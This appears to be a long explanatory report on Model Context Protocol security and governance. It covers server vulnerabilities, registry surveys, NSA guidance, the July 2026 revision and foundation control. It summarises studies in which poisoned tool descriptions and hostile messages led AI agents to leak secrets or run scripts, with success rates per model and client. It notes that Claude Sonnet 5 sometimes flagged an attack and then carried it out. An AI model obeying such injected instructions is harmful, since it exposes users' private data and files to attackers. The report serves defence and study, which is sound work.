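One of the most serious flaws was in mcp-remote, a program that lets applications built for local servers connect to remote ones. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer and potentially take it over. JFrog, the software security company that found it, called it the first case of full remote code execution in a real-world scenario on the machine of someone connecting to an untrusted MCP server. The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and the maintainer promptly fixed it in version 0.1.16. An American government assessment in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, recorded no exploitation, but the assessment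 dates from the day the database published the flaw.

MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, accepted commands without checking who had sent them, so an attacker could run code on a developer's machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 and advises developers to install version 0.14.1 or later.

WhatsApp users have faced both flaws in server software and hostile messages that a model may obey. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), older versions of one WhatsApp MCP server had a component that required no login, which let an attacker send messages and steal files. Version 0.2.1 fixed that flaw. But no update to the server can reliably stop a model from obeying a hostile message, because the server has to deliver messages to the model.

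### Seven clients and four poisoned tools

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how seven client applications handle poisoned tool descriptions. In November 2025 they connected each client to a malicious server on an isolated machine and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They rated a client safe if it prevented the attack, partial if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and unsafe if the attack succeeded undetected.

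| Client | Reading private files | Recording the user's activity | Creating a deceptive link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
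| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Some were safe only because Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a text terminal, which couldn't produce a deceptive link in these tests. Five of the seven clients didn't check descriptions when a server connected, so they often relied on the model to refuse.

Huang and colleagues recommend Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work. Their own table doesn't clearly support this, because Cline ran a remote script and three other clients did as well overall as Claude Desktop. The script results are also hard to interpret because, according to the detailed notes, Cursor and Cline ran it "when explicitly instructed", which suggests that the poisoned description may not have been enough by itself.

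The study also argues that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Claude Desktop and Claude Code got different results with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the client clearly matters to some extent. But Cursor used its default mix of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used an older Claude model. The study therefore can't show how much of Cursor's poor result was due to Cursor itself rather than its models. All these products have probably changed since.

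### Tests on newer models

A larger test separates the model more carefully from the software around it. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models. They ran each model through 11 frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, and also through OpenAI's API without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations in July 2026. The agents had working tools and a folder with a planted secret, and a separate server recorded whether anything reached the attacker's address.

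Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that gave a result, or 22.9%. The separate server received the secret itself in only 255 cases, about 2.8%. The 2.8% figure understates the danger. About half of the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which were dummies that sent nothing on, but a real attacker's server could have kept whatever the agent gave it.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
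|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. A low score may not always reflect good judgment. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models completed the same tasks without an attack, so a model that is bad at using tools could look safe. This might help explain why the fairly small Gemma 3 did better than GPT-5.5. Some developers may also have used the attack techniques in training, since they were already published.

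Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the attack in its text and then carried it out. A host that checks the model's text for warnings would also need to block the tool call.

None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions, and in nine of the 12 set-ups the attack success rate was between 23% and 26%. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they saw came from the models. The averages support this conclusion better than the results for individual models do. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups. The Pydantic AI framework did better than most because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

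In *COPEX*, Birhan and colleagues report much higher success rates for a broader mix of attacks. They held the surrounding software fixed, ran 125 scenarios three times on each of nine models, and found an average success rate of 64.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, 44.3%, and Grok 4.3 the highest, 81.6%. The two studies measured different things, so the gap between Opus 4.7's rate here and Opus 4.8's 1.5% in the other study doesn't show how much Anthropic improved between versions. Some of the attacks in *COPEX* tamper with the network connection, where the model can't see them, and one of these succeeded against every model.

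The tests are more useful for comparing models and finding out which defences work, since neither average measures how likely users are to encounter an attack.

### What each defence stops and misses

User approval works best when the harmful action looks out of place, such as a calculator's request to read a password file, and badly when the action resembles what the user asked for. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the dialog showed a message to an unfamiliar phone number, but the stolen chats were outside the visible part of the text. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline display every input, but the user may have to scroll sideways to see it all. Invariant Labs also points out that many people choose "Always Allow" to avoid the interruptions, which stops the dialog from appearing.

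Narrow permissions are more dependable because they limit the damage even when the model has been fooled. If the GitHub user had given the agent access only to the public repository, it couldn't have leaked the private ones. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. But some tasks need powerful permissions. An assistant that answers WhatsApp messages needs permission to read and send them, and an attacker needs only those same permissions.

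GitHub (2025) later added a narrower check that looks for passwords and access keys in tool calls involving public repositories. It would block one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but it probably wouldn't have caught the salary or the plans to move, because neither looks like a password.

Using servers in separate conversations with the model stops one server's description from changing how the model uses another server. The user could keep WhatsApp in one conversation and unfamiliar servers in a different one, though this would be less convenient. Running a malicious server's code in a sealed environment would not be enough, because it would limit what the code can do to the computer but the server's description would still reach the model. Separate conversations also don't protect against a hostile message from a server the user needs.

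Willison's test for the risk of leaks is whether an agent can access private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents most leaks, though the agent might still delete something.

Checking descriptions catches the crudest attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because those descriptions contained instructions to use another tool. If an assistant company scanned 10,000 descriptions, 100 of them poisoned, the scanner would catch about 44 of the poisoned ones at those rates and flag about 713 harmless ones, so only one warning in 17 would be genuine. Comparing a description with the version the user approved would produce fewer false alarms, but it catches only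 changes made after approval.

A scanner that uses a language model can check results too. In tests by Birhan and colleagues, scanning both the user's request and the text from servers cut the success of eight attacks by about half. But the scanner reads a result only after the tool has run, so it can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file. Labels such as "read-only" are no more reliable here than in WebMCP, so Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to treat them as untrusted by default.

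Switching to a stronger model is probably the easiest large improvement for most users, since they can often do it without changing anything else, but it is a poor last line of defence. At the failure rates in the July test, about four in 1,000 attacked agents would fail with Claude Fable 5 and about 497 with Amazon Nova Pro. Even the lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can show the same text to thousands of agents, and a real attacker would choose the method that works best. Some attacks also depend little on the model's judgment. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that newer models resisted some misleading descriptions better than older ones did, but attacks on the way web pages register tools still succeeded almost every time.

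### How much of this is MCP's fault

Hostile text in tool results is a risk for any agent that reads material from strangers. OpenAI warned about it in 2023, before MCP existed, and a browser agent can encounter the same kind of text on a web page. The software flaws were in particular programs, whose developers could fix them without changing the protocol.

Poisoned descriptions and interference are more closely tied to MCP, though they can occur in any system where outsiders describe their own tools. ChatGPT's plugins also came with descriptions for the model, but OpenAI decided which plugins to allow. MCP lets a user connect a stranger's server in minutes, alongside servers that hold email and private files. It also allows descriptions of any length, and it recommends but doesn't require that a person be able to refuse a call. MCP didn't create this weakness, but the convenience that makes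 it popular gives attackers many more opportunities to exploit it.

It is unclear who should fix this. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, said its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which make two other frameworks, regard a connected server as one the user has chosen to trust. deepset expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service. That is reasonable advice for a company with a security team, but an ordinary customer who adds a daily-fact tool has no practical way to follow it.

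## What surveys of deployed servers and official guidance say about security

An entry in the official MCP registry is good evidence of who published a server, but it is almost no help in judging whether the server is safe.

### What the registry checks

The registry holds a short record for each server, with its name, a description, and directions for finding and running it. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, only the owner of a web domain or GitHub account can publish servers under that name. An impostor therefore can't use the hypothetical airline's domain, though they could register a similar one. If an entry points to a package on the npm store, the rules also require the package to contain the server's name, so nobody can claim another developer's package.

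The registry's maintainers leave scanning the code to npm and similar stores, and to marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. Before the launch, Antanavicius, a maintainer, told the software security company Socket that the project would start without code scanning or measures against tool poisoning and might add them later. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025, without warranties (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and was still a preview in July 2026.

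Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says that maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. It tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Even after a removal, the server's record usually stays available, marked as deleted, and each marketplace has to remove the server from its own listings.

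This is reasonable for a list intended for marketplaces. The documentation says assistants shouldn't read the registry directly, and a marketplace can add its own checks. But marketplaces don't have to do this, so a server listed in one may have passed no more checks than a server listed only in the registry.

The registry also has no record of a server's tools. According to Model Context Protocol, a developer can't alter the record of a published version, and so must publish a new version to change the description or address. A remote server's tools can change without a new version.

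### Flaws in the code of 14,353 servers

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) of Texas Tech University collected the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 versions. Kraishan could get source code for 14,353 servers and used a program to search it for 31 patterns that suggest one of eight kinds of problem, four of them high-severity. The program flagged 1,599 of these servers, or 11.1%, for at least one high-severity problem.

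Such searches often raise false alarms, so Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand for each kind of problem the program had found. The share of findings that were real gives the correction:

corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × (real findings ÷ findings checked)

For servers open to unauthenticated connections, this is (1,373 ÷ 14,353) × (30 ÷ 42), or 6.83%.

| High-severity problem | Servers flagged | Share flagged | Real findings | Corrected share |
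|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to unauthenticated connections | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Passes a caller's token to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| May run a caller's input as a command | 152 | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | None to check | None found |

The corrected shares add up to 7.55%, which Kraishan rounds to 7.6%, or about 1,080 servers. The sum counts a server twice if it has two of these problems, but only about 2% of servers had more than one kind of problem at any severity. The correction doesn't account for flaws the program missed. Kraishan found two real flaws in 120 files that the program had passed as clean, and one person made all these judgements.

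About nine-tenths of the corrected total comes from open connections, meaning settings the program flagged because they accept connections from any network address, accept requests from any website, or turn off sign-in. These settings may be harmless on a server that provides public timetables, and Kraishan didn't run the servers or try to exploit them, so the findings are warning signs rather than proven weaknesses.

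The absence of tool poisoning is only partly reassuring. Poisoned descriptions as obvious as those in the published demonstrations seem to be very rare in the registry, but a pattern search would miss disguised ones. One malicious server with many users could also do more harm than hundreds of carelessly built ones that nobody uses. Half of the registered servers have at most one star on GitHub, where users star projects they like.

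Choosing a popular server helps a little. Before correction, the program flagged high-severity problems in 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers and 11.1% of all scanned servers.

### How often servers change

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 40.6% had changed silently, which in this study means that the description or destination changed but the identifiers didn't. Most changes were rewritten descriptions, and even correcting a typo would count as a silent change.

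In a smaller, more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900), the registry entry kept the same name but began pointing to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, such as a garden shop changing its hosting company. But an attacker who had taken over the shop's account could make the same change, and the registry would record it the same way. Existing users might not follow the move at once, since a client may keep the address it saved when they connected.

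The odds of a high-severity finding were nearly three times as high for servers with silent changes as for those without. Kraishan attributes both to less disciplined developers, which seems more likely than the changes causing the flaws.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed.

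These results show much less change than Kraishan's 40.6%, but the two studies don't clearly disagree, because they use different denominators. Kraishan's figure leaves out servers with only one version, which can't have changed. About 3,610 servers had changed silently, or 17% of all 21,643. Kraishan's data also went back eleven months, to September 2025.

Bharti also shows that such rates are easy to exaggerate. On a typical day, 1.47% of servers changed, but the same servers kept changing, and the 5% that changed most produced 61% of all changes. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, 36% of servers would have changed after 30 days, three times the real figure.

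A marketplace would do better to recheck a server's description whenever its text changes, about 39 times a day for the whole registry, than to recheck only the servers that have changed most often. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Periodic reviews of every server would also cover new ones.

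Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner, so has an interest in recommending frequent checks. However, most of the data and code are public, and Bharti acknowledges that about 4% of the scanner's current verdicts concerned descriptions that developers had since replaced. Half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner issued them.

Neither study observed live tools. A server that kept its registry entry and rewrote every tool would look unchanged in both.

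### What 91.8% without OAuth means

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026 for servers running on the internet, confirmed 640 and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the kind of sign-in that MCP recommends.

The figure is a poor guide to MCP servers in general, because Padilla left out servers that answered the initial check with an authentication error. Suppose 1,000 servers are online, 600 return that error, and 367 of the other 400 lack OAuth. Leaving out the 600 gives a figure of about 92%, although the servers found without OAuth make up only about 37% of the total.

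A server without OAuth may still require a password-like key. In one of Padilla's four rounds, 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, let callers use tools without any credential. These servers are closer to what most people would call unprotected, though some may offer only public information.

The 68 flaws that Padilla confirmed by hand are stronger evidence. Padilla reported them privately to the developers before publishing any. One let outsiders alter a server's database queries, and another could have exposed the credentials of a cloud account. The 640 servers also listed 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server's machine without a login. Padilla identified these largely from the servers' descriptions of their tools, and one server can offer many tools.

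Many of the servers were short-lived. Three days after one round, 193 of its 464 servers had disappeared. Some were probably experiments with nothing valuable on them. Padilla worked alone, under the name CobaltoSec, using purpose-built scanning tools. Padilla has a professional interest in showing that the tools find problems, but they are open source, so others can check the findings.

The two code and server surveys seem to contradict each other on tool poisoning. Kraishan's program found none in 14,353 servers, while Padilla's flagged 47 of 414. Padilla's category is broader and includes tools whose definitions changed without notice between two checks. Padilla's counts also come from automated signals, and Padilla asks readers to treat them as estimates.

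Scanners disagree just as widely about overall risk. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July study of 64,611 servers in which existing scanners rated 96.89% as risky, though the researchers judged these ratings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Schipper has a stake in defending that scanner's method, but the gap is so large that neither percentage means much unless the reader knows how risk was defined.

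### The NSA's complaints and the July revision

The NSA wrote its May 2026 guidance mainly for organisations that use MCP for important or sensitive work. The guidance, which refers to the November 2025 specification, concludes that security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The next revision, in July, was probably not a reply to the NSA, because MCP's maintainers locked its release candidate on 21 May, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Going by Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the July revision partly addressed six of the guidance's eight complaints and did not address the other two.

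| The NSA's complaint | What the July revision did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access control: many servers need no sign-in, and MCP has no standard way to exchange users' roles | Made the sign-in rules stricter but kept sign-in optional | Partly answered |
| Data handling: weak checks on messages that may contain hidden instructions or code | Allowed more precise schemas and added rules for processing them safely | Partly answered |
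| Approval: a trusted server can gain new abilities without asking the user again | Added no duty to renew consent | Left |
| Tokens and sessions: thieves can reuse them, and a repeated request may act twice | Removed sessions and tied credentials to their issuer, but didn't require tokens to expire | Partly answered |
| Poor set-up: developers deploy servers without restrictions or separation between tasks | Added no secure defaults or isolation | Left |
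| Inconsistent behaviour: different software handles the same message differently | Required a conformance test before a new standard feature becomes final | Partly answered |
| Audit logs: many servers record little or nothing | Standardised the labels for tracing a request across systems, but didn't require logs | Partly answered |
| Overload: complex or repeated requests can exhaust a server | Made rate limits and caching easier, but set no limits | Partly answered |

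The revision did more to address a broader complaint in the guidance's summary, that MCP lets servers make requests of clients. A server may now make these requests only while it is handling a request from the client, a limit that used to be just a recommendation. The maintainers have also deprecated sampling, one type of server request.

The lack of a rule on approval matters most for silent changes. Even if a client subscribes to change notices, the host doesn't have to show them to the user or ask for consent again, and a malicious server could withhold them.

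The revision may have made repeated requests more of a problem. Previously, a client that lost its connection could reconnect and receive the reply it had missed. Now the reply is lost, and the client has to send the request again with a new identifier. If the garden shop has already charged for a hose when the connection breaks, the second request could buy another one unless the shop recognises the repeat. MCP doesn't guard against this, so the shop has to do it, as careful shops already do on their websites.

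Some of the complaints are only partly about MCP. The NSA's example of inconsistent behaviour is a travel assistant that may or may not connect a request with an earlier email about holiday plans. Whether it does depends on the model and the host, and no message format could make every assistant interpret the email the same way.

Akamai, which sells internet security services, reached a similar conclusion about the revision before its release. According to SC Media's summary, *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), Akamai found that the revision removes some risks from the protocol but gives developers and platform operators more responsibility. SC Media also writes that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", which is wrong because servers still don't have to require sign-in.

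Older servers may also not have kept up with new rules, as Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. Kraishan's data supports this. The program flagged a high-severity problem in 44% of the 308 servers that still list the deprecated HTTP+SSE connection method, compared with 12% of those that list its replacement. Neither figure is corrected for false alarms.

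### What the NSA recommends

The guidance makes nine recommendations. A hospital that wants an agent to read patient records would need to:

1. Choose servers that someone still maintains, and review their code.
2. Separate sensitive tools from public ones, and preferably run the servers for private data itself.
3. Check every input against what the tool should accept.
4. Run tools in a sealed environment with few permissions.
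5. Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or reuse them.
6. Treat every tool's output as untrusted before passing it on.
7. Log each call, with its inputs and the identities involved.
8. Keep an inventory of its MCP software and fix known flaws.
9. Scan its own network for unprotected or unauthorised servers.

Most of this is ordinary security practice, and a hospital with a competent technical team could do much of it without changes to MCP. Signing messages is harder because MCP has no standard signature for them. The hospital could sign messages between its own programs, but an outside service would have to agree to the same format.

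The NSA also suggests using the MCP registry service to make approved servers available inside an organisation. The public registry doesn't accept private servers, and its maintainers don't support people who run copies of its software. The hospital would have to build or buy a private registry, which can use the same interface as the public one.

The guidance names four tools for network scans. They should be more reliable for finding a server that answers without a login than for judging whether a description is malicious. Kraishan's program was much better at detecting open connections than command injection, where five of every six findings were false alarms.

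### The proposal for attested admission

MCP has no standard way for a host to decide which servers to trust. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each server publish a small document, signed by someone the host trusts, that states the server's identity and the most sensitive kind of data it may handle. Before using any tool, the host would check the signature and then allow only the tools on its own list for that server. It would also log each decision in a way that reveals later tampering.

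Suppose the hospital admits a mail server but lists only its tools for searching and drafting. If a hostile email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox and the agent tries to follow it, the host will block the request, even though the server has a tool for deleting it. This list is probably the most useful part of the proposal, and a host can adopt it without changes to MCP.

The signed document needs much wider agreement. Public servers don't publish such documents today, and their operators have little reason to until hosts accept a common format. Each organisation would also have to choose signers, protect the list of their keys and decide what data each server may receive. The signers could become gatekeepers themselves, because a small garden shop that couldn't get a recognised signature might lose access to cautious hosts even if its server was safe.

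Admission also gives the host little assurance about a server's later behavior. An approved server could misuse the data it receives through a permitted tool, or change what the tool does while keeping its name. Metere leaves these problems to separate monitoring. A signer's key can expire, but the design has no quick way to withdraw a server's approval or revoke a stolen key.

Metere works for Enclawed, whose software already includes the system. In one test, a language model invented 27,025 different tool names to get past the list, and the software refused them all. The software accepts only exact matches, so the test shows that it works as designed, but not that the approved servers are safe. The July revision doesn't include the proposal.

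### Who does the work

The registry relies on package stores and marketplaces to check code. The protocol's maintainers rely on hosts and servers, and several framework makers rely on users. Each has a plausible reason, but together they leave a lot of the security work to whoever connects a server. A developer who puts a server online over a weekend probably won't read the NSA's advice, though a bank can pay people to follow it.

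When someone skips the checks, other people may suffer for it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen history would include messages from friends who had never connected an MCP server. If an agent books the wrong flights, the airline's staff may have to sort them out.

Safer default settings would move some of this work to people who can do it once for everyone. Kraishan wants development kits to accept only connections from the same machine by default. Padilla wants remote servers to require OAuth by default, and points out that the databases Redis and Elasticsearch once had open defaults that led to a large clean-up. Most of the serious problems in Kraishan's survey are open connections, so a few kit maintainers could prevent many of them in new servers. Developers of servers that are meant to be public, such as one for a timetable, would have to change a setting or two.

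To address silent changes, Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that host applications require users to approve a server again if it moves to a different host. Users would soon ignore requests to approve every reworded description, but requests to approve a new host would be rare, because only 370 of the 21,643 registered servers had moved by August 2026.

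## Who writes the standards

Anyone who wanted to change MCP, for example to make users approve a server again after it moves to another host, would have to persuade a group of eight maintainers. The group is led by two Anthropic employees who can veto any decision. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025, but that didn't change these powers.

### What the foundation owns and who pays for it

MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the AAIF. Under MCP's governance rules, the project sits in a legal entity called LF Projects, whose policies cover its trademarks. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and normally license it under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy and change it. Google or the garden shop could therefore publish its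 own version of MCP if it disliked a decision, but AI assistants would be unlikely to support the shop's version.

Members pay for the foundation, and the Agentic AI Foundation gives the largest payers the most say:

| Membership | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | A part in electing a shared board seat |
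| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Working groups and committee nominations |
| Associate | Free to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

There are only eight Platinum places. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists the holders as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the listed price of $350,000 each, they contribute a total of $2.8 million a year.

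According to Model Context Protocol, the board decides on budgets, investments, recruitment and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction. The board also appointed a Technical Committee to set entry requirements for new projects and review applications. Each Platinum member has one representative on the committee, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley, who works for AWS and chairs the board, wants these technologies to develop openly instead of under "the proprietary control of a few companies". Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, but eight companies hold all its seats.

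Membership grew from fewer than 40 organisations to more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The newcomers bring money and people to the working groups but gain little power on the board, where Shopify's Zhong Wu represented all Gold members as of February.

The board can still influence MCP indirectly by choosing which other projects to support. It recently made it easier for projects to join the foundation. Surtani (2026), its chief technology officer, describes a new "Sandbox" phase for young projects that can't yet show wide use in production.

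### The people who can change MCP

Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as a development kit. Core Maintainers steer the specification and meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove Core Maintainers. The project gives these roles to individuals, so its list leaves out their employers. Nalley, Model Context Protocol (2026), McCaffrey and the Agentic AI Foundation identify most of them:

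| Person | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Google |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft |
| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | AWS |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Not stated |

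Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. LF Projects and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve them. There are eight Core Maintainers, including the leads, so a change needs six votes, and the three known Anthropic employees could block a change by voting together. They would rarely need to, because the leads could decline to propose the change.

The project chose individual membership partly to "prevent capture by any single organization", according to the original Model Context Protocol governance proposal. The rule stops Anthropic from sending a replacement when an employee leaves the group. But it also lets the balance between companies shift without a vote, because maintainers keep their roles when they change employers. Delimarsky, for example, used to work at Microsoft.

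### How the handshake disappeared

The July 2026 revision removed MCP's opening handshake because of a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) called "Make MCP Stateless", or SEP-2575. Model Context Protocol's index dates the proposal to 18 June 2025. Model Context Protocol lists Jonathan Hefner and Mark Roth as its writers and Google's Van Gent as its sponsor.

The rules have changed a little since then. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a new proposal goes through these steps:

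1. The author takes the idea to the working group responsible for that part of MCP and builds a working prototype.
2. The working group agrees to sponsor the proposal. If it finds no sponsor within 180 days, the maintainers close it, but the author can revive it later.
3. The Core Maintainers accept it, reject it or return it with comments. They consider the prototype, the benefits, the support it has, and whether it fits the project's roadmap.
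4. The author of an accepted proposal writes the specification text and completes a reference implementation, a working example of the change. Someone also writes a conformance test if the proposal changes how the protocol behaves.
5. The sponsor checks that everything is complete and marks the proposal final.

Hefner and Roth mainly argued that sessions made large servers hard to run. They considered making the handshake optional, but Model Context Protocol records that they rejected this because developers would have had to build and test two ways of doing everything. Companies with large servers had similar complaints. McCaffrey told Arcade, which sells software for agents, that traffic figures from Microsoft's own servers had strongly motivated her. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first ran its server without sessions and later added session identifiers only to track which clients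 were making calls.

The revision that included the change came out just over 13 months after the proposal's date in the index.

A conformance test sends messages to software and checks its responses against the specification. For this proposal, a test could send a call without a protocol version and check that the server rejects it. The project also requires a file that matches every "MUST" and "SHOULD" in a proposal to a test, or explains why no test exists. The reference implementation has to pass the tests. Any developer can run them on their own software, according to Model Context Protocol.

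*Conformance Coverage*, a table kept by an outside developer, shows a passing run of the official tests for the proposal SEP-2575. The proposal's section on the reference implementation still contains only the word "TODO", although test versions of several development kits supported the change before July. The proposal also requires the client's name, which the published Model Context Protocol specification only recommends including. Where the two differ, the specification takes precedence, so developers shouldn't build from the proposal.

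### Twelve months' notice and its exceptions

Early versions of MCP could drop a feature with almost no warning. The March 2025 version let clients send several messages in one batch, and the June version removed this. MCP's deprecation policy now requires a core feature to remain for at least twelve months after the release that marks it as deprecated. The main development kits must also warn developers who use a deprecated feature.

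The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated sampling, which lets a server use the host's model. Sampling can't be removed in a release published before 28 July 2027. The protocol has since moved to two releases a year, on the last Tuesdays of March and September, so sampling should remain until at least 28 September 2027. It may last longer, because removal isn't automatic.

The maintainers can shorten the notice period to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk that they can't fix in place. The policy also gave the older HTTP+SSE connection method only three more months, because the specification had called it deprecated long before the policy existed. The method could be removed in the release planned for 30 March 2027. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a migration guide based on the release candidate, gives July 2027 as the earliest date, so a service that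 relies on the guide could still be using the method when it is removed.

According to the Model Context Protocol's release-candidate announcement, removing a feature would also require a separate proposal. The final policy doesn't require one, so a service that wants to keep a feature should object when someone first proposes to deprecate it. Small services could easily miss that first proposal. Very low use is one permitted reason for deprecation, but the project has no shared usage data and relies on reports from development kit maintainers.

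### How extensions can set practice first

The twelve-month rule covers only the core specification. Many new features now start as extensions, which have their own maintainers and release schedules. A company can put an extension into a popular assistant and attract developers before other companies have agreed on it.

MCP Apps developed partly in this way, since it built on OpenAI's existing kit for ChatGPT. The extension was formally proposed on 21 November 2025 and became official on 26 January 2026. By then OpenAI had settled some of the design through its own product. A small assistant company could have written an equally good kit, but fewer services would have had a reason to use it.

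The result was still better for services than separate formats for ChatGPT and Claude, because a shop can now build one page for both assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI worked on the extension together. Trying a feature as an extension also keeps a bad design out of the core protocol. The Tasks feature moved out of the core after production use revealed problems, and developers who had adopted the experimental version had to rewrite their software.

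### A2A, the W3C and the IETF

A2A has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, as MCP does, since August 2026. AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as A2A's founding organisations at the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) says that A2A, MCP and the foundation's other projects are now "governed in the same way". That is true of the foundation's budget and board, but each project makes its own technical decisions, so MCP's Lead Maintainers have no veto over A2A.

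The W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, have older and more formal procedures.

| Question | MCP | W3C | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part? | Anyone may contribute, and existing maintainers control promotion | Anyone may join a Community Group; Working Groups are mainly for paying members and invited experts | Anyone, as an individual and without a membership fee |
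| Who can block a decision? | The Lead Maintainers | No single company; a council settles formal objections | No single participant; a steering group approves standards, and people can appeal |
| What happens with patents? | Contributors license the patents that their own contributions need | Working Group participants promise free licences for essential patents, with limited exceptions | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, but may charge for them |
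| Who represents users, small sites and governments? | They have no reserved seats | They have no reserved seats, but specialists review accessibility, privacy and security | They have no reserved seats, but guidance says to put end users first |

The patent rules could matter even to a company that only uses a standard. Suppose a software company attends MCP meetings, contributes nothing, and holds a patent on a method that someone else proposes. The Apache licence doesn't oblige the company to let others use the patent. In a W3C Working Group, the company would have to license the patent for free unless it had excluded the patent in time. WebMCP is still in a Community Group, so it doesn't yet have this full protection.

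The W3C and IETF also make it harder for one company to stop a proposal, but they can't make anyone adopt the result, and participating still takes time. A browser company can pay several engineers to follow a discussion for two years, while the owner of a garden shop is unlikely to attend even one free meeting.

### What governments are doing

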